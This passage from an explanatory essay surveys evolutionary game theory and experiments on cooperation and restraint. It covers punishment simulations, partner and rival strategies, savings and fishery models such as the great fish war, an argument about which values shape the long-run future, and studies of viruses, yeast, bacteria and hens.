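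The simulated agents play in groups of 5 to 25. Each agent inherits a probability of contributing and a probability of punishing any free rider it meets. A contribution costs 1 and gives every group member a fixed benefit, which ranges from 0.2 to 1 across simulations. Punishing costs the punisher 1 and the free rider 0.9, so an agent can't gain an advantage just by harming others. Agents remember who has punished them and always contribute when one of those agents is in their group. At the end of a generation, agents have offspring in proportion to their earnings, and the offspring scatter at random across the whole population.

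In one typical run, with groups of five and a benefit of 0.8, the probability of punishing settled at about 20%, so an agent that withheld had a 59% chance of being punished by at least one of the other four. The probability of contributing without any prompting rose to about 90%. Punishing benefits the punisher here because it loses 1 once and gains 0.8 each time the reformed free rider contributes in its presence, so it comes out ahead after two such rounds. In groups of 20, agents punished only about one free rider in ten, but at least 90% of agents contributed. When Krasnow and colleagues removed the agents' memory, so that punishment could no longer change anyone's behaviour, punishing almost disappeared, and so did cooperation.

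The result for large groups depends heavily on the fixed benefit per member. With a benefit of 0.8, one contribution produces a total benefit of 4 in a group of five but 20 in a group of 25. In the doubling game, a contribution always produces a total of 2. Split among 25 people, that is 0.08 each, less than half the smallest benefit Krasnow and colleagues tried. Differences in this benefit accounted for about 80% of the variation in how often agents contributed unprompted. The simulations therefore fit goods that serve everyone equally well in a group of any size, such as a warning of a raid, much better than goods that people have to divide, such as a catch of fish.

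The model works "without group selection" only in the sense that it has no lasting groups that die out, conquer each other or copy each other's norms. A punisher can still earn less than a contributor in the same group who never punishes, and can make up for this because groups with punishers earn more than groups without them. Under Price's equation, this is selection between groups.

Supporters of cultural group selection have a different answer to the second-order free rider. Boyd and Richerson also modelled punishers who punish anyone who fails to punish, which discourages people from leaving punishment to others. But such punishment could just as well uphold a pointless norm, such as a ban on wearing blue, so supporters still rely on competition between groups to explain why so many norms are useful.

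Krasnow and colleagues doubt that real people punish others for failing to punish. Their own model can't settle the matter, because its agents can't punish contributors and so could never enforce a harmful norm. The disagreement is partly about whom people punish, which experiments with human players can test.

### Partners and rivals

Much of the research on repeated dealing between two people distinguishes two kinds of strategy, partners and rivals. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) describes a partner as a player who aims for the payoff from mutual cooperation but punishes defectors so that they earn less than that. A rival makes sure never to earn less than the other player.

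In a two-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, each player gets 1.5 if both contribute and 1 if neither does. If only one contributes, he gets 0.75 and the other gets 1.75. Someone who always withholds is a rival, because he can never get less than the other player. Tit-for-tat, which starts by contributing and then copies the other player's last move, is a partner if the game is likely enough to continue.

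| Ten rounds between | First player's total | Second player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat | 15 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat and a player who always withholds | 9.75 | 10.75 |
| Two players who always withhold | 10 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but two players who use it earn 50% more than two who always withhold. A rival, meaning a player who must never finish behind, can't contribute first when the game might end at any time, because the other player could withhold in that round and finish ahead. Two rivals therefore never start cooperating.

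If the game goes on forever, the single round that tit-for-tat loses makes no difference to the average payoff, and tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival. This holds only if nobody makes mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating, and their average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

Martin Nowak, who with Traulsen developed the model of splitting groups, studied partners and rivals with Christian Hilbe and others. He told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that very few possible strategies are of either type, "but evolution always leads to one or the other". The outcome depends on conditions such as population size.

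In a very small population, a person can come out ahead by lowering other people's payoffs. In the fivefold game, someone who withholds loses 0.25 but leaves his three companions even worse off. If these four are the whole population, he now has the highest payoff. But if there are other groups in which everyone contributes and gets 5, his payoff of 4.75 is lower than theirs.

| Total population | Payoff of the one who withholds | Average payoff of everyone else |
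|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 4.75 | 4.66 |
| 16 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 4.80 |

With fewer than 16 people, selection that rewards doing better than the average of the others favours withholding, even though withholding makes everyone poorer, including the person who does it. In a larger population, harming three companions hardly lowers that average, so the withholder's own loss matters more. The economist Mark Schaffer explained this effect in a 1988 analysis of selection in finite populations. Because of this effect, a contest between two or three competitors is a poor guide to what would spread among thousands.

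Large populations also help cooperation in another way. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated players whose choices depended on what both players did in the last round or two. Players tended to copy others who earned more and occasionally switched to a random new strategy. In populations of 100, payoffs stayed low in many games where one player pays a cost to give the other a larger benefit. With 1,000 players and a 1% chance of switching at random, cooperation took over. In populations of 1,000 or 10,000, it reached high levels even when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit.

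Cooperation usually breaks down in these simulations because players become too lenient. When everyone cooperates, a player who would never retaliate does as well as one who would, so leniency can spread by chance until defectors can exploit it. Random switching between strategies slows the spread of leniency by keeping a large population diverse. Cooperation fails if switching is very rare or very common, and it does much worse if new strategies seldom have a probability of cooperating near 0 or 1 in a given situation. Repetition alone can therefore sustain cooperation, but only under particular assumptions about how new strategies arise.

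### Repetition and competition together

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, tested competition between groups and repeated dealing, first separately and then together. They wanted to explain why people cooperate even with someone they will probably never meet again. In their game, two players each start with an endowment of 1. The first player gives any part of it to the second, who then gives back any part of his own endowment. Each recipient gets double the amount given. Both players end with 2 if they give everything and with 1 if they give nothing.

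A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift. "Escalators" give more than they received until both players are giving everything. "De-escalators" give less than they received until both are giving nothing. A third type, which Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous, gives more than it received after small gifts and less after large ones, so gifts settle at an intermediate size.

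Each simulated population has 40 groups of 24. Efferson and colleagues varied how many people migrate and when, how often groups move around, how reliably the richer group wins a contest, which strategies can arise, and which are present at the start. They simulated 50 populations for each of the 936 resulting combinations.

| | Partners meet once | Partners meet 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Groups don't compete | Little or no cooperation | Cooperation often spreads but doesn't last if ambiguous strategies can arise |
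| Groups compete | Cooperation only under a narrow set of conditions | High cooperation under a wide range of conditions |

Without group competition, escalators often take over at first. Once everyone gives everything, it makes no difference how strongly a player would respond to a smaller gift, so this part of the strategy drifts. Suppose a player saves 0.1 per round by giving less. Because gifts double, he loses 0.16 if his partner gives 0.08 less in response, but if the partner gives only 0.04 less, he loses 0.08 and comes out ahead. Ambiguous strategies spread among partners who have become this lenient, and de-escalators then replace them. Increasing the number of meetings from 100 to 1,000 had little or no effect, and cooperation stayed very low even when gifts were quadrupled instead of doubled.

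Competition between groups supported cooperation on its own only if no more than 8 of the 24 members migrated in each generation, the richer group won very reliably, and people migrated before playing the game. People who migrated afterwards took their gains with them, which left a cooperative group with less for the contest.

When repeated dealing was combined with competition between groups, cooperation often persisted even where neither could sustain it alone. It could spread from a population of entirely selfish players, in some cases even when 16 of a group's 24 members migrated each generation. Only 4–7% of the variation in strategies lay between groups, compared with about 80% in Boyd and colleagues' simulations with strong imitation. Such small differences can be enough because repeated dealing already makes cooperation advantageous within a group, and competition only has to stop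 it from breaking down. In these cases, players evolved to escalate cooperation with members of their own group and de-escalate it with outsiders.

Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka, two groups of horticulturalists in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart, and nobody remembered any hostilities between them. Each participant received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal labour, and played the game once. Players knew only which group their partner came from. The second player decided how much to return for each possible gift, from zero to five kina, before learning what the first player had given.

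First players gave much more to members of their own group than to outsiders. Their odds of giving more than any particular amount were about six times as high with a partner from their own group, and second players' odds were nearly five times as high. On average, second players returned more than they had received when their partner was from their own group, and less when their partner was an outsider. Of the three scenarios that Efferson and colleagues modelled, only the one with both repetition and group competition reliably predicted this pattern.

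This is a good match, but it is weak evidence about how the behaviour evolved. People could also learn during their lives that neighbours return favours more reliably than strangers do, and might follow that habit in an experiment. The prediction about outsiders is also less impressive than it looks, because dealings with outsiders had little effect on success in the model. Part of the response to them therefore drifted at random, and this drift helped produce de-escalation. The human data come from 143 people in one region, though researchers have since attempted a replication with language models.

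Efferson and colleagues' broader claim, that repetition alone doesn't reliably produce cooperation, conflicts with Nowak's later simulations. Population size can't fully explain the difference, because Efferson and colleagues used 960 players, in 40 groups of 24, and Nowak got full cooperation with 1,000. But Nowak's players all mix in one population and either cooperate or defect in each round, so they can't give slightly less than their partner did. A lobsterman can set slightly more traps than his share, so the gradual erosion of cooperation in Efferson and colleagues' model is relevant to harvest restraint. However, he shares the water with a whole harbor gang, and their model covers only dealings between pairs.

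## Models of saving, harvesting and growth

In the games above, players start every round with the same endowment, but with savings and fish stocks, whatever people consume this year reduces what they have next year. Saving is the simpler case, because a family that saves for a second oven doesn't have to share it.

### Two groups with savings

Suppose two groups each start with capital of 100, which earns 10% a year. One consumes 2% of its capital each year and the other 7%. Both reinvest the rest of their earnings, so their capital grows by 8% and 3% a year.

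| Year | Thrifty group's capital | Spending group's capital | Thrifty group's share | Thrifty group consumes | Spending group consumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 216 | 134 | 62% | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| 25 | 685 | 209 | 77% | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| 50 | 4,690 | 438 | 91% | 94 | 31 |

After 50 years, the thrifty group's capital has grown about 47-fold and the spending group's about 4.4-fold. But the thrifty group consumes less every year until year 27, and its total consumption takes 41 years to catch up. Many of the original savers would die before then, so they would need to care about their successors to keep saving this much.

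The spending group also gets richer, but its share of total wealth shrinks. This matters if the groups compete for things in limited supply, such as land or political influence.

### The most patient household

Economists usually explain saving by patience, which they measure with a discount factor, δ. Someone with a δ of 0.97 values satisfaction next year at 97% of the same satisfaction now. The discount factor has the same mathematical role as the chance of another round in a repeated game, because both multiply the value of later payoffs.

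Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient households would end up with all the wealth. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) derives a version of this result for households that earn wages, save and cannot borrow. The return on capital falls as capital accumulates, until it just compensates the most patient household for waiting. If that household has a discount factor (δ) of 0.97, the return settles at about 3.1% a year. A household with a δ of 0.95 would need 5.3% to keep its savings, so it spends them and then lives on its wages.

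The patient household can own all the capital without receiving all the income. If wages make up two thirds of income and two households earn equal wages, the impatient one still gets a third of the total. Becker's result also describes a steady state, and Becker and Foias showed in 1987 that some paths in the same model never settle there.

### Patience and good judgement

Savers also have to choose what to invest in. In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which investment rules accumulate wealth fastest, and they later worked out how patience and judgement trade off. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, consider traders who can buy a claim on every possible outcome, which economists call a complete market. In their main example, a trader consumes a fraction 1 − δ of his wealth each period and divides the rest among the outcomes according to how likely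 he thinks they are. A trader's survival index is

*s* = log δ − Σ *ρ* log(*ρ*/*ρ̂*)

where *ρ* is the true probability of an outcome, *ρ̂* is the trader's estimate, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The second term is zero for correct beliefs and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning that his consumption falls towards zero.

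Suppose three traders bet on a fair coin:

| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Loss from wrong beliefs | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.95 | 50% | 0 | −0.051 |
| Ben | 0.98 | 60% | 0.020 | −0.041 |
| Carl | 0.98 | 70% | 0.087 | −0.107 |

Ben's patience more than makes up for his error, so he drives out Ann, who is right about the coin. Carl is as patient as Ben, but his error is too large for him to survive against either Ben or Ann. Patience matters even more if traders learn from experience and their errors shrink towards zero, because the less patient trader then vanishes however quickly he learns.

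These results assume that total wealth stays within fixed limits, or at least doesn't grow too fast. That is why the losers' consumption falls to zero here, whereas the spending group in the first example keeps getting richer. The results also require complete markets, in which people can buy a claim on every outcome. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley show that without complete markets, attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and the market may no longer select the traders with the best beliefs.

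### When savings are not safe

The two-group example assumes equal returns, no redistribution or seizure, and heirs as patient as the founders. Small departures from these assumptions matter less than one might expect, but large ones can cancel the advantage of thrift.

The spending group would grow as fast as the thrifty one if it earned 15% on its capital instead of 10%. This could happen if some of its consumption makes its members more productive, as spending on schools or health care might.

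A tax that takes the same percentage of everyone's capital hardly affects how the groups' shares change, because it lowers both growth rates by the same amount. But if the government divided the proceeds equally between the groups, the thrifty group's share would level off at about 84% with a 2% annual tax and about 71% with a 5% tax. Seizure can remove the advantage of saving. If the thrifty group lost half its capital every 15 years while its rival lost nothing, it would barely gain on the rival.

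A thrifty group can keep its lead even if its heirs are less patient than its founders. If the heirs start consuming 7% after 25 years, their share of the capital stays at 77%. Their share falls only if they consume more or earn less than their rivals.

The threat of seizure can also make patience a disadvantage. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) models a society of farmers and sheriffs. A farmer invests some of his wheat to produce more, while a sheriff invests some of his in the means to punish and then demands a payment from the farmer. Punishment comes one period after a refusal, so a patient farmer fears it more and the sheriff can demand more from him.

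Suppose each farmer starts with one bushel, a harvest is the square root of the amount invested, and a sheriff's investment can destroy 1.1 times what the same investment could grow. Suppose also that sheriffs provide services worth 0.25 bushels to the farmers they meet.

| | Patient farmer (δ = 1) | Impatient farmer (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Total wheat, no sheriff | 1.25 | 1.19 |
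| Payment to a sheriff | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Total wheat after meeting a sheriff | 0.90 | 1.29 |

The patient farmer produces more than the impatient one but does worse if he meets a sheriff. With these numbers, impatient farmers do better on average when more than about 14% of farmers' meetings are with sheriffs. Levine and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, patient and impatient farmers can coexist indefinitely while the sheriffs evolve to be ever more patient.

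The model assumes that sheriffs can tell how patient a farmer is. If they couldn't, they would have to demand the same from patient and impatient farmers. Even so, the model suggests a risk in repeated dealings, since the fear of future loss that keeps patient people cooperative can also make them easier to extort.

### Who will influence the distant future?

In 2013 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano extended the case for patience from wealth to influence in general. He argued that people who care about the distant future have reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves now, whatever they want that future to look like. An altruist who wants people to be happy in a thousand years has as much reason to save as someone who wants his own dynasty to rule then. By this argument, both should gain influence at the expense of people who care only about their own lifetimes.

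Christiano argues that competition need not eventually eliminate altruism. If selection rewards patience, patient people with generous aims may do as well as those with selfish aims. He also expects the surviving preferences to be fairly good, because much of people's selfishness concerns their own near future.

Christiano gives two reasons why this hasn't already happened. People and animals rarely plan backwards from distant goals, and they pass on their values imperfectly. Children differ from their parents, and a foundation has to hire staff from the general population, and their values gradually replace the founder's. He thinks machine intelligence could remove these obstacles if each generation could choose the values of the next.

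*Should we expect the future to be good* breaks this argument into premises and disputes each of them. One objection is that fanatics can also care about the distant future. In one example, 1% of a population are altruists with a long view, 0.2% are fanatics and the rest care only about the short term. The altruists spread at a rate of 1.5 and the fanatics at 1.8, compared with 1 for everyone else. The altruists' share rises to just over 20%, then falls as the fanatics take over. These rates are invented and, even according to the critique, no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead permanently. But the example shows that a group more patient than most can still lose to rivals that are both patient and better at recruiting.

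Another objection is that people who care about the long run may hesitate to act because they worry about unintended consequences and doubt their own values. Someone with short-term goals can reshape institutions for his own benefit, with effects that last long after he is gone. People can also gain influence by seizing power. Patience doesn't guarantee that they will succeed, and scruples make it harder.

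Altruists must also choose between giving now and giving later, which Christiano's argument covers only briefly. A group that gives 5% of its capital to the poor every year grows no faster than one that spends the same 5% on luxuries. The argument therefore favours altruists who can postpone their giving much more than those who want to relieve suffering now.

### A lake with one owner

Harvest restraint differs from thrift because the resource, unlike money in a bank, grows more slowly when there is too much of it. Suppose a lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and a stock of *S* tonnes grows each year by

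0.5 × *S* × (1 − *S*/100)

This is logistic growth. A stock of 20 tonnes adds only 8 tonnes a year because few fish are breeding, and a stock of 80 tonnes also adds only 8 because the lake is crowded. Growth peaks at 12.5 tonnes a year when the stock is 50 tonnes. A group that owns the lake can keep the stock at that level and catch 12.5 tonnes every year.

Suppose a second group owns an identical lake, also starting with 50 tonnes of fish, and catches 40% of its stock every year. It gets 20 tonnes in the first year and 17 in the second. Its annual catch falls below the restrained group's in the sixth year, and its total catch falls behind in the fourteenth. Its stock eventually settles at 20 tonnes and its catch at 8 tonnes a year. If it took 50% or more each year, its fish would die out.

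This is the contest Wynne-Edwards had in mind. The restrained group takes more than a decade to win it, even when nobody moves between the lakes.

### When a rival can fish there

If a rival starts fishing on the restrained group's lake and also takes 12.5 tonnes a year, the fish are gone in the fourth year. Real fishers would probably adjust as their catches fell, so suppose instead that each group fishes a fixed percentage of the stock, chosen to maximize its own lasting catch given what the others take. The groups are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them can do better by changing its percentage alone.

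| Groups fishing the lake | Share of stock each takes | Stock | Total annual catch | Catch per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 33.3 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 10% | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9.1 | 4.1 | 0.4 |

Each group takes a smaller share of the stock as the number of groups rises, but together they take more of it. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) derives the same pattern for a series of equilibria in which the total harvest falls towards zero as the number of players grows. This happens because each group bears only part of the loss when it thins out the stock. Impatience isn't the cause, since everyone in this example cares only about the lasting catch.

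With two groups on the lake, the total catch falls only from 12.5 to 11.1, but the original owner's catch falls by more than half. The main benefit of a boundary here is that the owner doesn't have to share.

### The great fish war

International disputes over fishing rights led Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, to study how two countries exploit the same stock when both think ahead. If the stock is *y* and the countries catch *q*₁ and *q*₂, next year's stock is

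(*y* − *q*₁ − *q*₂)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. The units are such that an untouched stock settles at 1. A country's satisfaction in a year is the logarithm of its catch, so an extra tonne matters more when catches are small, and it discounts future years by δ.

Masoudi and Santugini (2014), in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*, restate the solution for two equally patient countries. The share of the stock that each country takes is

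- (1 − αδ)/(2 − αδ) if they compete
- (1 − αδ)/2 if they cooperate

The formulas come from comparing the value of catching one more fish now with the value of leaving it in the sea. A competing country takes (1 − αδ)/(αδ) fish for every fish left in the sea. Cooperating countries each take half as many for every fish left, because they count the benefit to both countries.

For example, if α is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, competing countries each take about 35% of the stock, and cooperating countries each take 27.5%. The table shows where the stock and the annual catches settle. It also includes a case in which one country keeps to the cooperative share while the other takes the share that is best for itself.

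| | Stock | Country A's catch | Country B's catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.450 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Only A restrains itself | 0.326 | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| Both compete | 0.290 | 0.103 | 0.103 |

Each country catches 20% more fish if both cooperate than if both compete. But if only A restrains itself, B catches more than it would under cooperation, and A catches less than it would by competing. The two countries are like members of a group in which A contributes and B free rides. A may catch less than B even if all of A's fishermen cooperate with one another by respecting the national limit.

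The loss from competing grows with the number of countries. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) sets out the game for any number of countries. With the same values of α and δ, two competing countries together catch 83% of what they could catch by cooperating, and ten catch 28%.

Patience is an advantage in Becker's model but a handicap here. If country A is patient (δ = 0.9) and country B is impatient (δ = 0.5), A takes 23% of the stock each year and B takes 57%. The stock settles at 0.19, where A catches 0.045 a year and B catches 0.110. A leaves fish because it values next year's catch, but B takes most of them. In a related game, Joosten (2011) also found that a much less patient player exploits the more patient one. *A Great Fish War Model with Asymmetric Players* (2010) shows that unequal patience also affects whether countries benefit from forming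 a coalition.

Expectations about a rival's growth can speed up the depletion. In Masoudi and Santugini's model, the countries' demand for fish changes over time. If country A expects to need more fish in future, it cuts its catch now to preserve the stock. Country B then catches more, since it expects A to leave less for it later. If the countries cooperated, both would cut back.

In Levhari and Mirman's model, countries respond only to the current stock, not to each other's past behaviour. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let them threaten retaliation, as players do in repeated games. Threats can leave both countries better off, though repeated or severe defections limit how much cooperation is possible. Retaliation is harder here than in the doubling game, partly because overfishing to punish a rival also damages the stock the punisher needs.

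The same mathematics applies to a shared savings fund. A single family with a δ of 0.98 and the same kind of preferences would consume 2% of its savings a year. If four such families share a fund and each can withdraw as much as it likes, they withdraw about 7.5% a year in total, slightly more than the spending group in the first example. Ten families withdraw 17%, so a fund that earns 10% a year shrinks. Each family is as patient as the single family, but it withdraws more because it knows the others can take whatever it leaves.

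### Fast or efficient

A group can also waste a resource by using it quickly. In 2001 Thomas Pfeiffer, Stefan Schuster and Sebastian Bonhoeffer analysed the trade-off between speed and yield in how cells make ATP, the molecule that powers most cell processes. Fermentation makes 2 ATP from each molecule of glucose, while respiration makes roughly 30. But a cell that also ferments can make ATP faster than one that only respires, as long as it has plenty of sugar.

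Suppose a fast cell uses 10 units of sugar an hour and gets 2 units of energy from each. An efficient cell uses 1 unit an hour and gets 15 units of energy from it.

| | Fast cell | Efficient cell |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per hour while sugar lasts | 20 | 15 |
| Energy from a shared supply of 110 | 200 | 150 |
| Energy from a private supply of 55 | 110 | 825 |

If the two cells share a supply of sugar, the fast cell gets more energy because it uses up most of the sugar before the efficient cell can. If each cell has its own supply, the efficient cell gets more than seven times as much energy, but only if it has 55 hours to use its sugar. The fast cell finishes its supply in five and a half hours. If it can always move to a fresh supply, it stays ahead, producing 20 units of energy an hour while the efficient cell produces 15.

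Efficient cells therefore win only when supplies are both private and scarce. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer described efficient use of a shared resource as a form of cooperation, and argued that it can evolve where cells mostly stay near their relatives. This is another example of assortment, because the sugar an efficient cell leaves then goes mainly to other efficient cells. Biologists have since tested the idea with microbes.

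Thrift also gives a group an advantage sooner than harvest restraint does. A group that reinvests its income grows faster from the first year, while one that leaves fish in the lake or extracts energy slowly starts out behind and has to survive until the greedy group's supply runs down.

### What decides the contest

The thriftier group is likely to win a contest that lasts for decades if both groups can keep what they save and earn similar returns. In the first example, the thrifty group could spend almost 5% of its capital on defence every year and still outgrow the spending group, even if that group spent nothing on defence. The spending group has its best chance of taking its rival's capital by force early on, because the groups' incomes start equal but by year 25 it earns less than a third of what the thrifty group does.

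When outsiders can reach the resource, keeping them out matters more than restraint. The lake's owner catches 12.5 tonnes of fish a year alone but 5.6 tonnes when competing with a rival, so keeping the rival out is worth up to 6.9 tonnes a year. If guarding the lake costs more than those fish are worth, the owner does better to let the rival in and compete, unless the two can agree on limits and enforce them.

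The faster group wins when there are always fresh resources to move to, or when whoever claims a resource first can keep it. It can also win if the contest ends early. The group that overfishes its own lake leads in total catch for thirteen years. If it uses that lead to build boats and seize the restrained group's lake, its own stock declines too late to change the outcome.

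## Experiments with microbes, viruses and hens

Biologists can test some of these models with bacteria and viruses, which go through many generations in a few days. A virus can't plan ahead or care about its companions, so restraint spreads only if restrained viruses leave more descendants.

*Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* describes a test with two versions of a virus that infects bacteria that have a protective capsule. One version carried a gene for an enzyme that helps viruses get past the capsule. The enzyme drifts through the culture, so other viruses can use it too. The other version made no enzyme and, all else being equal, grew faster. The enzyme makers multiplied more than the other version when each had its own bacteria, but less when the two shared bacteria. As in the doubling game, a group of contributors beat a group of free riders, but free riders beat contributors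 in a mixed group.

The separate cultures ran so briefly that mutants without the gene had no time to appear and take over. In a longer experiment they might have, so keeping rivals out doesn't protect cooperators forever.

### Viruses that spare their hosts

In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues studied restraint in T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. They grew the virus and the bacteria in a large network of small wells and let some of them migrate between wells. "Rapacious" viruses entered and left their hosts quickly and soon killed off the bacteria in a well. "Prudent" viruses were slower and produced more offspring when they had a well to themselves, but rapacious viruses displaced them when the two shared a well.

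Prudent viruses came to dominate when migrants could reach only nearby wells, but rapacious viruses evolved and took over when migrants could reach any well.

Rapacious viruses that can spread to any well keep finding fresh bacteria and outcompeting the prudent viruses they meet. If they can spread only to neighbouring wells, they often arrive where their relatives have already used up the bacteria. *Social Bacteriophages* explains the success of prudent viruses by assortment. When viruses don't travel far, prudent ones mostly share bacteria with each other, and groups with rapacious viruses grow quickly at first but fall behind later. This fits Maynard Smith's condition about greedy groups and their neighbours' food.

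Bashey (2007) cites a second experiment, by Boots and Mealor, in which reduced migration also led to more prudent parasites. Bashey notes that in both experiments the parasites infected fewer hosts but did not exploit each one any less. This resembles harvest restraint in a fishery. Later work on T4 found that mutations in a single gene were enough to make the virus more virulent, and could explain why the better competitors were less productive. The prudent viruses therefore persisted even though a single mutation could produce a more virulent competitor.

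### Private food

Other experiments tested the trade-off between using sugar quickly and using it efficiently. *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast* (MacLean and Gudelj, 2006) put two strains of yeast in competition. The strains were genetically identical except in how they broke down glucose. "Cooperators" used it efficiently, while "cheaters" used it in a way that maximised their own reproduction at the group's expense. Depending on how conditions varied in space and over time, either one strain eliminated the other or both survived.

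In *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013) gave each cell of *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used in making cheese, its own food. They dispersed a culture in oil as tiny droplets of water, so that a single cell founded the population in each droplet. Once the cells had grown, the researchers merged the droplets and used a sample of the mixed cells to start the next set. If a cell produces more descendants from the same food, those descendants therefore found more of the next droplets, even if they grow slowly.

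*Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* gives ATP yields for two strains used in this work. When sugar is plentiful, the ordinary strain gets 2 molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose, while a slower-growing mutant gets 3. The ordinary strain wins in an ordinary culture, but in droplets the mutant became more common with each transfer. If a cell's descendants are proportional to the ATP it makes, the ratio of mutant to ordinary cells rises by 50% at each transfer, and the mutant would go from 1% of the population to a majority in 12 transfers.

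Efficient mutants also arose spontaneously in the droplets. They took up glucose differently and grew more slowly, but produced more biomass from the same food. Similar methods have since worked with other microbes. *Double emulsions* reports that growing bacteria from stool in droplets favoured slower-growing kinds, and attributes this to cells in different droplets not competing for food. In a doctoral thesis, Govindaraju (2025) describes droplet-grown yeast mutants that produce more biomass and more cells from glucose.

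When sugar is plentiful, *E. coli* turns part of its glucose into acetate, which biologists often regard as waste. Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021), in *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, put the bacteria through 53 rounds of growth in droplets and expected them to make less acetate. But the evolved strain they studied in detail made as much acetate per unit of glucose as its ancestor. It produced roughly 10% more biomass and divided it into cells that were 11% smaller, which gave it 23% more cells. It also grew 39% faster on glucose, partly because mutations had repaired a defect in the ancestor. After another 25 rounds, all 15 strains tested still made acetate.

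The explanation is that *E. coli* can eat the acetate once the glucose is gone, whereas *L. lactis* can't eat its own by-product. In a droplet, no rival can take the acetate first. The cells also shrink while feeding on it, so they can divide with less new material. Making acetate is therefore less wasteful than it looks if the cell that made it can eat it later. This complicates the model of fast and efficient cells, which left out the fast cell's by-products. A private food supply still favours cells that get more out of it, but they don't always do so by using it slowly.

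### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Efficient cells in droplets never have to share their food with fast ones. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, tested whether cooperators could spread even while sharing with free riders. They engineered two strains of *E. coli*: "producers", which make a molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on an antibiotic-resistance gene, and non-producers, which have the same gene but depend on the molecule that producers release.

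Chuang and colleagues grew the strains in 12 proportions, from no producers to only producers, in a medium containing the antibiotic. After 12 to 13 hours, non-producers had outgrown producers in every mixture, but the mixtures that started with more producers had grown larger. When they pooled the ten cultures that contained both strains, the overall share of producers had risen by 10.5 percentage points on average. These living cells showed the same pattern as the earlier two-group example.

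The experimenters had made these groups very different from each other on purpose. To find out whether chance could do the same, they diluted a half-and-half mixture so heavily that only a few cells landed in each of 288 wells. The smaller the number of founders, the more often a producer starts in a well with no non-producers:

| Average founders per well | Producers that start without non-producers |
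|---|---|
| 2.4 | 30% |
| 4.8 | 9% |
| 9.6 | 0.8% |
| 19.2 | less than 0.01% |

These percentages assume that cells land at random. In the experiment, the overall share of producers rose when the average number of founders was small enough.

Chuang and colleagues then repeated the process, starting with 10% producers and an average of two to three founders per well. After each round they pooled all the wells and diluted the mixture again. Within five rounds, producers made up more than 95% of the population. With an average of 2.5 founders, about nine in ten producers would have started the first round alongside non-producers, but nearly four in five non-producers would have started in wells without producers, where the antibiotic held them back.

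Complete mixing between rounds helped the cooperators here, although unrestricted migration favoured greedy viruses in Kerr's experiment. The timing of the mixing explains the difference. Chuang and colleagues mixed the cells only after the groups had grown, then diluted them into new groups that again differed by chance, so the extra offspring of a successful group could start new groups in any well. In Kerr's experiment, migrants joined viruses already living in a well, so greedy migrants could exploit the bacteria that prudent viruses had spared.

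Ending a round early can favour one kind of cooperation and hurt another. Producers help their group grow faster, whereas efficient cells make their group larger in the end. If the cultures had grown until they stopped on their own, one that started with 20% producers would have ended up about as large as one that started with 80%, and producers would have lost their advantage. In droplets, efficient cells do best if growth continues until the food is gone.

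Groups with very few founders are not always best for cooperation. Some microbes benefit from their cooperative trait only when a partner gives something back. In droplet experiments with such microbes, cooperators spread only if each droplet started with an intermediate number of cells. A cooperator may have no partner if there are too few cells, and is likely to share the droplet with cheaters if there are too many.

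Adding cooperators also doesn't always help the group. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that yeast populations did best when both types were present. In their model, this happens only under certain conditions, including that cells use resources inefficiently when they have plenty and can't accurately sense how much cooperation the group needs. Beyond some point, an extra cooperator then makes a sacrifice to provide something the group partly wastes.

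### Hens selected by the cage

Hens that share a cage may peck each other to death, especially if their beaks are untrimmed. A farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs may be choosing those that do well by bullying their companions. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began a breeding experiment that selected hens by group instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole, based on how the group did. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that each cage held nine hens.

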